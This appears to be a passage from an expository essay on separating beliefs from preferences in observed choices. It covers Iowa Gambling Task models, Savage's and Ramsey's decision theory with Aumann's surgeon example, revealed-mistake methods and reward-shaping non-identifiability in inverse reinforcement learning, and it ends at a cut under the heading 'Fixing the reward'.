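Researchers usually begin with parameter recovery. They simulate players whose parameters they know, fit the model to the simulated choices, and check how closely the estimates follow the true values. When Ligneul did this with parameters taken from 504 real players, the correlation for loss aversion was only 0.55 in PVL-Delta and 0.48 in a related model that includes habit. At 0.55, true differences between players account for about 30% of the variation in the estimates. Ligneul concluded that the game is not well suited to estimating loss aversion. He left loss aversion out of his own model, which includes a bonus for decks the player has not tried recently, and found that adding it did not improve the fit.

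ORL did better, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.89. But its simulated players learned at two different rates because the model has two rates built in. Good recovery therefore shows that a researcher could measure the two rates in people who learn that way, but not that real players do. Fitting ORL to a player with a low loss weight and a single learning rate might well produce a low $\alpha_-$.

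Experimenters can also try to change one parameter at a time. Steingroever and colleagues fitted PVL-Delta to data from an experiment in which one group played the ordinary game for 150 cards and three other groups played a modified version.

- One group had instructions to pay more attention to rewards and treat losses as less important. Their estimated loss weight was lower, as it should have been.
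- A second group had to hold five numbers in memory between choices, which should have made them forget earlier cards faster. Their learning rate showed no clear change, but their choices became more random.
- The third group heard that the payoffs might change after every ten cards, and also chose more randomly, as the researchers expected.

The result for the first group is the best evidence that $w$ measures something like preference, but people who pay less attention to losses may also learn less from them. PVL-Delta has no separate learning rate for losses, so either effect would lower $w$. The groups were also small, with 15 to 19 players each after exclusions.

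A third kind of test compares how well different models fit. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Models for the Iowa Gambling Task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013) reviews earlier comparisons and finds that no model consistently fitted best. In one of those studies, a version of PVL fitted the healthy players better, while Expectancy-Valence fitted the chronic cannabis users better, though still worse than a simple baseline. This makes it hard to tell whether drug users care less about losses, because the comparison needs one model that describes both groups.

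The largest recent comparison suggests a reason for the mixed results. In *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns*, Nedaei Janbesaraei, Hadian Rasanan and colleagues (2024) fitted ORL and Ligneul's model to data from 1,428 healthy and clinical participants, and simulated each model across its whole range of parameters. Simulated players preferred the losing decks in only 3% of simulations with ORL, compared with about 25% with Ligneul's model. ORL accordingly fitted best where most people had learned to prefer the profitable decks, but Ligneul's model did better overall.

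These percentages depend on the parameter ranges the researchers allowed, and a model that can produce more patterns is not necessarily closer to the truth. The fits were often inconclusive. On the choices of Maia and McClelland's students, for example, the two models differed by 60 points on one standard measure of fit, with a standard error of about 100. Yet the two models give different accounts of a player who neglects losses. ORL can represent her as learning slowly from losses, while Ligneul's model has no separate learning rate or weight for losses.

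The Soochow Gambling Task, which Dai and colleagues describe, is a harder test for the models. It keeps the average values of the four decks but changes how often they win. The losing decks win on four cards out of five and lose heavily on the other, while the profitable decks lose on four and win heavily on the other. Healthy people tend to choose the losing decks in this version, so some of their success in the original game may come from deck D, which is profitable and also wins often.

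Dai and colleagues had 26 opiate users and 27 other people play both games, and fitted 18 models to the results. The best model valued wins and losses separately before combining them, and it also gave the most consistent estimates for each person across the two games. This consistency suggests that the parameters reflect a lasting trait of the player. But a habit of learning slowly from losses could last as long as an indifference to them, and the best model had no separate learning rate for losses to distinguish the two.

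### Reliability and what it leaves open

The traditional score in the game, the share of cards from profitable decks, measures lasting differences between people poorly. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues had 50 students play the game, and 46 of them played again about a month later. The correlation between the two scores was 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.63. When the researchers estimated ORL's parameters for both sessions together, the parameters' correlations between sessions were higher, from 0.64 to 0.82.

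Part of that improvement comes from a method that accounts for measurement error and uses data from each session to improve the estimates for the other. The higher figures reflect how stable the underlying traits seem to be once the model has removed the noise, not how accurately a single game could measure a student's traits.

The students who reported more depression also had higher learning rates after losses. They may have learned faster from losses, or they may have minded losing more, which could produce a similar result because ORL has no loss weight. The difference matters to a clinician because seeing the whole record might help a person who overreacts to one bad outcome but not a person who feels every loss keenly.

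*The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (Pike, Board and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test in which 548 people completed five other tasks, and 115 of them repeated the tasks two weeks later. Parameter recovery was generally good, and test-retest reliability was good to excellent. Yet parameters that should measure similar things in different tasks were mostly unrelated, except for those describing how consistently people choose the options they value more. A person's learning rate in one task, for example, was a poor predictor of their learning rate in another. A parameter can therefore be easy to recover and stable over time without measuring the general trait its name suggests.

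### Asking players what they know

A more direct approach is to ask players what they believe. In a 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues paused the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten more, to ask players for everything they knew and felt about the game. They reported that healthy people began making good choices before they could explain why. They attributed this to the somatic marker hypothesis, the idea that bodily reactions linked to emotion can steer people away from bad choices before they are aware of the danger.

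Maia and McClelland suspected that such open questions missed much of what people knew. A player may keep a tentative idea to herself, or may not think of it until someone asks. They gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game, while another 20 answered the original questions. The questionnaire asked for a rating of each deck, the average result the student expected from it, what it paid, how often it carried a penalty and how large its penalties were. From the last three answers, the researchers worked out a second expected value:

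$$\text{expected net} = \text{payment} - \frac{\text{penalties per ten cards}}{10} \times \text{average penalty}.$$

Players 1 and 2 would answer the question about deck B's penalties differently, though they choose alike.

At every stage, most of the students could identify one of the two decks that had paid best in their own experience. Almost everyone who chose well also knew enough to explain the choice. Only two students chose well and could report a preference that neither numerical measure supported. One of them had been choosing at random for most of the game, and the other gave a sound reason in words. The two groups chose profitable decks at similar rates, so the long questionnaire did not seem to teach people how to play.

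On the questionnaire, students identified the good decks more reliably than they chose them, so ignorance does not explain all their bad choices. Maia and McClelland suggest that some students were exploring and others were taking risks. Softmax-style errors would produce the same gap between knowledge and choice. The questionnaire can therefore rule out ignorance as the explanation for a particular choice, but it does not distinguish among the other explanations.

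The students' answers have limits too. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that students may have produced their estimates only when asked, by recalling a few cards, and may not have used them while playing. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that the new experiment included no patients and did not measure skin conductance, the bodily signal in the original study. The lack of patients matters more here, because healthy students' answers don't show what the patients believed about the penalties. A detailed questionnaire might have shown how much the three patients who recognised the bad decks knew.

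### Betting on one's own choices

In 2007, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed a way to measure players' knowledge without relying on what they said. After choosing a deck, the player bets a small or a large amount on whether the choice will turn out well. If she knows that she has chosen a good deck, she should bet high to make more money. Players often bet low after good choices, and the researchers concluded that the players did not know their choices were good.

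That conclusion takes the player's attitude to losses for granted. Suppose a high bet puts an extra $10 at stake, which she wins if she is right and loses if she is wrong. If she thinks she is right with probability $q$ and gives losses a weight of $w$, she should bet high only when

$$q > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

Someone who weighs gains and losses equally will bet high only when she is more than 50% sure of winning. Someone who counts losses double needs to be more than 67% sure, so at 60% she will bet low and appear not to know what she is doing. Player 2, who gives losses a weight of only 0.342, will bet high whenever he is more than about 25% sure, so he would appear well informed even when he expected to lose.

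A wager used to measure awareness is itself a choice, so it mixes belief with preference, as the choice of a deck does. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, studied this in tasks where people had to detect a faint stimulus. Changing the size of the bets mostly changed how sure people needed to be before betting high. Konstantinidis and Shanks (2014), in *Don't bet on it! Wagering as a measure of awareness*, later challenged the use of wagers to measure awareness in decisions under uncertainty. To infer a player's beliefs from a bet, a researcher would have to measure the player's attitude to losses separately.

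### Hidden odds and stated odds

Choices with stated odds can measure that attitude, because false beliefs about payoffs should not affect the choices of a player who sees and understands what each option pays. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues found that labelling the decks can make a large difference, but different people played with and without labels. The comparison therefore shows how much ignorance matters on average, but not which players in the unlabelled game were misinformed and which liked the risk.

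An experimenter could have each person play both versions, estimate the loss weight from the choices with the labels on, and hold it fixed while inferring how that person learns from the choices with hidden payoffs. This would distinguish the slow learner from Player 2 in the example, because with the odds in view the slow learner would choose deck D and Player 2 would still prefer deck B.

The method works only if a person's attitude to losses is the same in both settings. Pike and colleagues gave participants tasks of both kinds. In one, people chose repeatedly among four doors whose chances of reward and punishment were hidden and kept changing. In another, they chose between a certain amount and a gamble with two stated outcomes, each with a 50% chance. Some gambles could end in a loss, so the researchers could study risk aversion and loss aversion without any learning. Similar parameters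 were mostly unrelated across the study's five tasks, so a loss weight estimated from stated gambles may poorly predict how the same person treats losses she has to learn about from experience.

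## How decision theory separates belief from utility, and when it cannot

An experimenter can also measure a player's beliefs with side bets, without changing them as labelling the decks does. Suppose he will turn over the next card from deck B himself, and he gives each of the two players who choose alike in the deck example a ticket that pays $100 if that card carries a penalty. He then asks each player for the lowest sum they would accept for the ticket. Player 1, who puts the chance of a penalty at 0.05, will accept $5, while Player 2, who puts it at 0.10, will want $10. Ticket holders have nothing to lose, so Player 2's low weight on losses does not affect his price.

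Decision theorists have generalized this idea. If an agent chooses consistently among enough bets, an observer can recover both her beliefs and her utilities, provided each prize is worth the same to her whichever event occurs.

### Ramsey's method

The price of a ticket measures belief directly only if the agent is risk-neutral. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) notes that the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti could identify beliefs from bets only under that restriction. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had avoided this restriction in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) explains that Ramsey first finds an even-odds event, uses it to measure utilities, and then uses the utilities to measure other beliefs.

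The observer needs an event that the agent does not care about in itself, which Ramsey called ethically neutral. The observer lets her choose between a bet that pays $100 if the event happens and one that pays $100 if it doesn't, with nothing for losing. If she wants the $100 but doesn't mind which bet she gets, she must think the event is as likely to happen as not. Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel tried the method in a laboratory in the 1950s, using a die with one nonsense syllable on three faces and a different one on the other three.

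The event now serves as a fair coin. Suppose the agent is indifferent between two bets on it, one paying $\omega_1$ or $\omega_4$ and the other paying $\omega_2$ or $\omega_3$. Every outcome has a probability of one half, so the halves cancel. As MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, show, this leaves

$$U(\omega_1) - U(\omega_2) = U(\omega_3) - U(\omega_4).$$

The observer can therefore compare differences in utility. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 100. If a woman is indifferent between $25 and a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing, $25 has a utility of 50. If she is also indifferent between $56.25 and a fair toss for $25 or $100, $56.25 has a utility of 75. More choices like these fill in the rest of her utility curve, which flattens as the amount of money grows, so she is risk-averse.

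The last step measures her belief about anything else, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. If she is indifferent between a sum $c$ for certain and a bet that pays $x$ if it rains and $z$ if it doesn't, her belief in rain is

$$b = \frac{U(c) - U(z)}{U(x) - U(z)}.$$

Suppose she would trade a bet that pays $100 if it rains for a certain $56.25. Her belief in rain is 75/100, or 0.75. An observer who assumed she was risk-neutral would estimate it at 0.5625 and mistake her risk aversion for doubt about the rain.

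### What Savage proved

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known general result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces it to the betting theory of Ramsey and de Finetti, and to the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that anyone whose preferences follow certain axioms behaves as if maximising a utility function.

In Savage's framework, a state settles everything the agent is uncertain about, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. The agent ranks all possible acts. If her ranking satisfies Savage's conditions, there is a single probability function $P$, and a utility function $u$ that is unique apart from its zero and unit, such that she weakly prefers act $f$ to act $g$ exactly when

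$$\int u(f(s))\, dP(s) \ \ge\ \int u(g(s))\, dP(s).$$

The integral is the sum of probability times utility, extended to infinitely many states.

Savage's method finds $P$ without first measuring utilities. If the agent would rather win $100 on rain than on some other event, she thinks rain is more likely. Suppose she thinks the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses are equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on 767 of the sequences, but would rather bet on 769 of them than on rain, she gives rain a probability between 0.749 and 0.751. More tosses would narrow this range. The shape of her utility curve does not matter, because every bet has the same two outcomes.

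This works only if her choices are consistent. She must be able to rank any two acts, her rankings must not contain cycles, and when two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states must not affect which act she prefers.

She must also rank a great many acts. Ten states and ten prizes already give ten billion acts, and Savage's theory requires infinitely many states. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) distinguish such richness conditions from the more intuitive axioms about preference. An agent can maximise expected utility without facing so many options, but an observer needs them to determine her probabilities.

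The last requirement is that a prize be worth the same in every state. Savage's third and fourth postulates express this idea, although neither guarantees it. The third requires that if the agent prefers one consequence to another, she still prefers it given any event that matters to her choices. The fourth requires that the event she prefers to bet on not depend on the size of the prize.

### Mr. Smith's bets

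Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, raised this difficulty in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971 and published in 1987. In Aumann's example, as Baccelli develops it, Mr. Smith is a surgeon whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his honest opinion of her chances, and a decision theorist offers to find out his opinion by letting him bet money on the outcome.

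Baccelli considers four ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death. In all of them, $x$ dollars have utility $x$ for him if she lives.

| If she dies, he would be | Worth of $x to him then | Chance he gives her death | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $\sqrt{x}$ | 1/2 | Different answers at different stakes |
| Ascetic | $-x$ | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
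| Devastated | The same for every $x$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Downhearted | $x/2$ | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The cautious husband's bets contradict each other. He can bet on his wife's death or on an event that has a 0.1 chance and can happen only if she lives. With $100 at stake, the bets are worth 5 and 10 to him, so he prefers the second. With $9 at stake, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the first. The ascetic husband would no longer want money if his wife died, so he would rather bet on an impossible event than on her death. Each husband violates one of Savage's postulates, so an observer can at least tell that something is wrong.

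The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy every postulate, so their choices give the observer no warning. To the downhearted husband, a $100 bet is worth 50 if it pays when his wife lives, but only 25 if it pays when she dies. He bets exactly like a man who values money equally in both cases and thinks she has a two-thirds chance of survival. If Mrs. Smith inferred his beliefs from his bets, she would overestimate the chance he gives her.

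Ramsey's method would give the same wrong answer, because the operation isn't neutral, even though the die with nonsense syllables is. A certain $33.33 is worth 33.33 to the husband if his wife lives and 16.67 if she dies. He gives each outcome a probability of one half, so the expected value is 25. A $100 bet on her death is also worth 25 to him. He would therefore swap one for the other, and the observer would put his belief in her death at a third.

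### Why the premise about prizes carries the weight

These cases arise because the agent's choices depend on the product of each state's probability and the utilities in that state. Doubling one state's probability and halving all the utilities in it leaves every product unchanged. The probabilities then add up to more than one, but dividing them all by their new total scales every act's expected utility by the same factor, so the agent's choices stay the same.

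More generally, multiply the probability of each state $s$ by any positive number $a(s)$ and divide the utilities in that state by the same number:

$$P'(s) = \frac{P(s)\,a(s)}{\sum_t P(t)\,a(t)}, \qquad u'_s(x) = \frac{u_s(x)}{a(s)}.$$

The new beliefs and utilities rank every act as the old ones did, so the two descriptions are observationally equivalent. Savage's probabilities are unique only if the observer assumes that utility does not depend on the state. Baccelli concludes that without this assumption, choices can show at most that the agent gives some states a probability above zero. More bets would not help, because Savage's agent has already ranked them all.

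Assuming that utility does not depend on the state may still not be enough to identify beliefs. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish et al., 1990) describes an agent who bets in two currencies, where the states are exchange rates. Suppose a euro will be worth either $1 or $2, and a trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar only in the first case and receiving a dollar only in the second. If dollars have a constant value to her, she thinks the two rates are equally likely. But a dollar is worth one euro in the first case and half a euro in the second, so if euros have a constant value to her, she thinks the second rate is twice as likely as the first. Utility is independent of the state in both descriptions, but the inferred probabilities depend on which currency the observer assumes has constant value.

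### Questions that no choice can answer

Savage replied to Aumann that the consequences needed a fuller description. Mr. Smith wins either $50 as a widower or $50 with his wife alive. If these count as different consequences, the difference in their value no longer violates the postulates. But Savage's agent must rank every act, including one that gives Mr. Smith $50 with his wife alive in the state where she has died. Baccelli objects to these impossible acts, and also to a remedy that eliminates every case of state-dependent utility by redescribing it. Insurance economists routinely assume such cases, in which the value of money to people depends on their health.

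The economist Jacques Drèze instead used cases where the agent can influence the event. An archer who will win $100 for missing a target has a reason to miss, so how he shoots gives information beyond which bets he accepts. This approach cannot help with Mr. Smith, who cannot influence whether his wife survives.

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler instead proposed asking about imaginary lotteries. Their working paper, *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), derives beliefs and utilities without restricting how preferences in one state relate to those in another. Suppose the downhearted husband is told to imagine that his wife has a two-thirds chance of dying. He would be indifferent between $100 if she dies and $100 if she lives. Since her death is twice as likely as her survival in this lottery, money must be worth half as much to him if she dies. His real bets favour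 her survival by two to one. The difference in the value of money fully explains that ratio, so he must think the two outcomes equally likely.

The beliefs inferred for Mr. Smith should not depend on which chances the questioner asks him to imagine. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) used preferences under a single hypothetical set of probabilities. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) shows that this does not guarantee unique beliefs, because the set is arbitrary. Karni and Schmeidler's original system does guarantee unique beliefs, but the agent must also compare lotteries with different chances of each state. Mr. Smith might have to say whether he prefers $100 with his wife certainly alive to nothing with his wife certainly dead. He can answer only hypothetically, because nobody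 could offer him that choice.

Imaginary lotteries would not reveal the devastated husband's belief either, but they would show that money means nothing to him if his wife dies. The observer would then know not to interpret his refusal to bet as confidence that she will survive. Baccelli argues that any complete solution for someone who cannot influence the event must go beyond choices in this way. The argument is hard to reject for the husbands who satisfy all of Savage's postulates, because an observer cannot infer different beliefs from identical choices.

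### What hidden payoffs take away

An observer of a game with hidden payoffs has far less evidence than Savage assumed. Savage's agent knows what each act pays in each state, but a player who picks deck B does not know what it pays, so the observer doesn't know which prizes she has in mind. If he treated the full contents and order of the decks as part of the state, picking deck B would be an act with known consequences in every state. But the number of states would be enormous, and the game would still offer only four of the possible acts.

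Even when she chooses only between decks B and D, and the size of every payment and penalty is known, her choice depends on two beliefs about penalties and on the utilities of four amounts of money. Fixing the zero and unit of utility leaves four unknowns. The observer has to infer them from a single number, the rate at which she picks B, and he may not know how reliably she follows her own values.

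*States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) points out that specifying states fully enough to resolve all uncertainty can make preferences impossible to observe. It proposes using contingencies, which may leave some uncertainty unresolved but which people can actually bet on. One such contingency is whether the next card from deck B carries a penalty. A side bet on it supplies evidence that the game does not, but may prompt the player to think about penalties she had been ignoring.

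### Asking for probabilities

Economists who study surveys or court records can rarely design side bets. Manski observes that they have usually assumed particular expectations and then inferred preferences from choices. He recommends asking people for their subjective probabilities instead, as survey researchers have increasingly done since the early 1990s. Economists can use the answers to replace or test their assumptions about expectations.

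This inference depends on people reporting the beliefs they act on. If Player 1 overstated the chance of a penalty by just two and a half percentage points, she would appear to give losses about half the weight of gains, although she weighs them equally.

Paying people for accurate answers encourages them to think carefully, but it also turns each answer into a bet. One common rule deducts from the payment the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A risk-neutral person earns the most on average by reporting her true belief. But the downhearted husband would maximize his expected utility by reporting a two-thirds chance that his wife will live, the same wrong figure inferred from his bets. Without payment, he would not have this reason to misreport his belief, but he would also have no financial reason to think carefully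 about it.

### Assuming that people just want the money

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, still use bets, but on events that few people could care about. They assume that a person's preference for money does not depend on the event, so her bets reveal her beliefs. They compare those beliefs with the true probabilities and look for a theory of her mistakes that also explains her choices elsewhere.

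In one of their examples, a person may bet on either side of a fair coin. A correct bet on tails wins $1 with probability 0.45, and a correct bet on heads wins $1 with probability 0.55. If she bets on tails, her belief $b$ in tails must satisfy $0.45b > 0.55(1-b)$, so $b$ must exceed 0.55. Both bets offer a chance at the same $1, so her attitude to risk does not affect this threshold.

Suppose she gives tails a probability of 0.5 before any flips, 0.55 after six heads and 0.45 after six tails. She seems to commit the gambler's fallacy, believing that tails is due after a run of heads. Knowing this helps us interpret her other choices. After six heads, she chooses to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she chooses the reverse. Both times she attaches blueberries to the side she thinks is more likely, so she presumably prefers them.

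Her mistake also affects which bets it would be better to offer her. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin give an example where a person who has just seen a coin land heads three times can win either $120 on heads and $90 on tails, or $85 on heads and $120 on tails. She takes the second bet, which averages $102.50, over the first, which averages $105. If the experimenter lowered one payment in each bet by a dollar but used a fresh coin, she would have no streak to mislead her and would choose a bet averaging $104.50, so she would do better despite the lower payments.

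Kőszegi and Rabin concede that a fully rational model could reproduce all of this behaviour by assuming that the bettor enjoys betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails. They reject such tastes as "wacky", a judgement about what people plausibly want that the bets cannot confirm. This judgement relies on Savage's premise that a prize is worth the same to someone whichever event occurs. The premise is easiest to believe for coin flips, because almost nobody cares how a coin lands, whereas Mr. Smith cares a great deal how the operation ends. A bet on the next card from deck B is a safer measure of belief if the experimenter turns the card over and the player doesn't receive its gain or loss, because a player who has just lost $1,150 may value another $100 differently.

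We can also know that someone is mistaken without knowing exactly what the mistake is. *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers* (Noor and Payró, 2026) shows that a belief in a self-correcting coin, whose bias changes with its history, can explain the evidence that people underestimate streaks. Someone who believed this would be wrong about coins but might reason sensibly from that belief.

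Another way to look for mistakes is to let people judge their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then gave them lottery choices that might violate those axioms. When participants' choices conflicted with axioms they had selected, many revised the choices to fit. This suggests that the original choices were errors, if a person's second thoughts express her preferences better than her first. A participant might also revise a choice because the experimenter has pointed out that it is inconsistent.

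### Mistakes in court records

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) asks when a researcher can detect mistaken predictions in records of real decisions, such as hiring, medical diagnosis and the release of defendants before trial. A judge who releases risky defendants may underestimate how likely they are to miss their court dates, or may dislike jailing people who have not been convicted. She may also know things about the defendants that the records leave out.

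Suppose a judge releases defendants whenever she thinks their chance of missing court is below some threshold. The threshold reflects her preferences, and the researcher lets it take any value. He assumes only that, for defendants facing the same charge, it does not depend on age. Suppose also that 35% of the younger defendants she releases miss court, while only 20% of the older defendants she jails would have done so. If her predictions were accurate, the threshold would have to be at least 35% to justify releasing the first group and at most 20% to justify jailing the second. No threshold can meet both conditions, so she must be misjudging the risks.

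The argument holds even if the judge has private information, however well it helps her sort the defendants. If her predictions are right, the average risk among those she releases cannot exceed her threshold, and the average among those she jails cannot fall below it.

The test requires an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some characteristic may affect the judge's predictions but not her preferences. Without this assumption, the same records could fit accurate predictions. For example, a judge who thinks jail does more harm to the young might set her threshold at a 40% risk of missing court for younger defendants and 15% for older ones. The researcher also has to estimate how many jailed defendants would have missed court if released, which nobody observes. When courts assign cases more or less at random, the researcher can bound this number using similar defendants who came before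 more lenient judges.

The exclusion restriction is harder to defend for a judge's view of age than for a gambler's view of a coin. But it only needs to hold for the characteristics the researcher uses in the test, and readers can see which ones those are and dispute the choice.

### Charity in interpretation

Philosophers of language have met a similar problem when interpreting what people say. Donald Davidson, who had tested Ramsey's method as a young man, imagined a companion who sees a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different position.) The companion may have a false belief about where the mast is, or may use the word "yawl" to mean a ketch, and the remark fits either explanation.

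Davidson held that an interpreter can make progress only by assuming that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true and largely coherent. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. David Lewis's 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation" extended it to desires. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man, Karl, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis's interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led, allowing for the errors such a life would make likely. Those beliefs and desires should also make sense of what Karl does.

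Charity is a normative assumption, one about what is rational or what people plausibly want, and observed behaviour cannot establish it. It also does not always favour one explanation. A man who has backed 100/1 outsiders for thirty years has had ample chance to learn how rarely they win, so an interpreter who is charitable about his beliefs will conclude that he enjoys the long gamble. One who is charitable about his desires will find it odd to pay so much for that enjoyment and conclude that he has misjudged the odds. Under Lewis's principle, the interpreter should make the man out to be as reasonable as possible overall, but his bets do not determine how much an odd taste should count against a false belief.

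## What can be recovered when the agent is assumed to be rational

Lewis's interpreter had to make Karl out to be as reasonable as possible. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually make a more exact assumption, that the agent chooses actions to maximize the expected discounted sum of some reward function, either perfectly or with the random variation of softmax choice. Even if this assumption is true, an observer with unlimited data cannot recover the reward function from behaviour alone. How much she can recover depends on whether she knows what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions.

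### Rewards for a perfect agent

Suppose first that she does know. The agent believes the true transition probabilities, and she has them too. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, in which they worked out every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. As Skalse and Abate note, they assumed that reward depends only on the agent's state. Let $V(s)$ be the discounted total the agent can expect from state $s$ if it keeps to its policy $\pi$. The policy is optimal exactly when

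$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V(s') \ \ge\ \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

for every state $s$ and every action $a$. In other words, no other action would lead, on average, to more valuable states.

A reward that is the same in every state always meets this condition. If every state gives a reward of 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, every state is worth 50, and both sides equal 50 whatever the agent does. An agent with nothing to gain from its choices could follow any policy, including the one she observed. Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that further experiments cannot exclude this explanation, because an indifferent agent might behave in any way in each new environment.

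Ng and Russell added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour. They preferred rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and rewards that are zero in most states. This rule excludes the constant reward, but it is a normative assumption about what a plausible reward looks like, because the behaviour fits the rejected rewards just as well.

### What softmax choices add

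A softmax agent is easier to read than a perfect one, because its mistakes carry information. If its reward were constant, it would choose every action equally often, so a lopsided pattern of choices rules that explanation out. The degree of lopsidedness also shows how much better one action is than another. Writing $\sigma$ for $1/\beta$, the amount of randomness in the agent's choices, the softmax rule gives

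$$\sigma \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

Rawat and Rust stress that the policy determines only these differences. In the card game, Players 1 and 2 had the same gap in value between decks B and D, though they put different values on each deck.

When choices come in sequence, each $Q$ combines the reward the agent gets now with the value of the situation it gets into:

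$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\sigma\right).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value a softmax agent expects from state $s$ before it chooses an action, if it keeps choosing by the same rule. The observer has to separate the immediate reward from the future value, but the policy doesn't determine how much belongs to each.

The classic example in economics is the replacement of bus engines, which John Rust modelled in 1987. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a depot manager inspects an engine every month, finds it either sound or worn, and decides whether to keep it or replace it. If he keeps a sound engine, it has a 0.1 chance of being worn the next month. A worn engine stays worn if he keeps it, and a replacement is always sound the next month. The discount factor is 0.9 and $\sigma$ is $1,000. The observer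 sees him replace 10% of sound engines and 50% of worn ones.

| Reward for | Keeping a sound engine | Replacing a sound engine | Keeping a worn engine | Replacing a worn engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-minded manager | $342 | −$2,000 | −$552 | −$2,000 |
| Short-sighted manager | −$105 | −$2,303 | −$693 | −$693 |

Both reward functions produce exactly this behaviour. The cost-minded manager earns money from a sound engine, loses money on a worn one, and pays $2,000 for a replacement because he expects it to save him money later. A sound engine and a worn one are worth the same to the short-sighted manager, so he has no reason to look ahead. He dislikes replacing sound engines and is indifferent about replacing worn ones. His rewards are the logarithms of the observed choice probabilities, multiplied by $1,000. Rawat and Rust use this logarithm to show that a reward function can fit behaviour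 perfectly and still be wrong.

### Reward shaping

The two rows of the table are related by reward shaping. For any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s')$$

leads to the same policy as $R$. Shaping works like a refundable deposit. If $\Phi$ is 10 for some state and $\gamma$ is 0.9, an action that leads there costs the agent an extra 9 now. On arrival the agent collects 10, which was worth 9 when it paid, so it has no new reason to go there or to stay away.

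Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof. Suppose that shaping raises the value of every state by $\Phi(s)$. The new value of an action is then

$$R'(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[V(s') + \Phi(s')\right] = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s),$$

because the terms in $\Phi(s')$ cancel. Every action in state $s$ has gained the same amount, so the softmax probabilities do not change. The value of the state has risen by $\Phi(s)$, as supposed.

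The converse also holds. If two reward functions produce the same policy, they give the same differences between action values in each state, so their action values differ by an amount $\Phi(s)$ that is the same for every action. Deriving the rewards from these action values gives the shaping formula again. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), explain the size of the ambiguity by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, which leaves one free number per state.

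Some of this freedom is harmless. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no decision, because the agent receives the constant whatever it does. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also harmless, though for a softmax agent the observer has to rescale $\sigma$ too. Amin and Singh treat rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and prove that a perfect agent would behave identically under both in every environment. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting $\sigma$ to 1, because choices cannot determine it separately from the scale of the rewards.

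All other shaping can matter when the environment changes, because the deposit and the refund no longer match. Suppose the depot hires a night crew, so that every engine will be sound next month whether the manager keeps or replaces it. His choice now affects only this month's rewards. The cost-minded manager does $1,448 better by keeping a worn engine than by replacing it, so he cuts his replacements of worn engines from 50% to 19%, while the short-sighted manager still replaces half of them.

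In the original environment, the observer can answer some questions about the manager's interests without knowing which reward is his. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of the policy is enough to compute the difference in value between any two policies. If the manager starts with a sound engine, replacing engines only when they are worn is worth $2,299 more than never replacing them. Both rows of the table give this figure because the deposits and refunds cancel over a whole sequence of choices, leaving only the $\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

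### Fixing the reward

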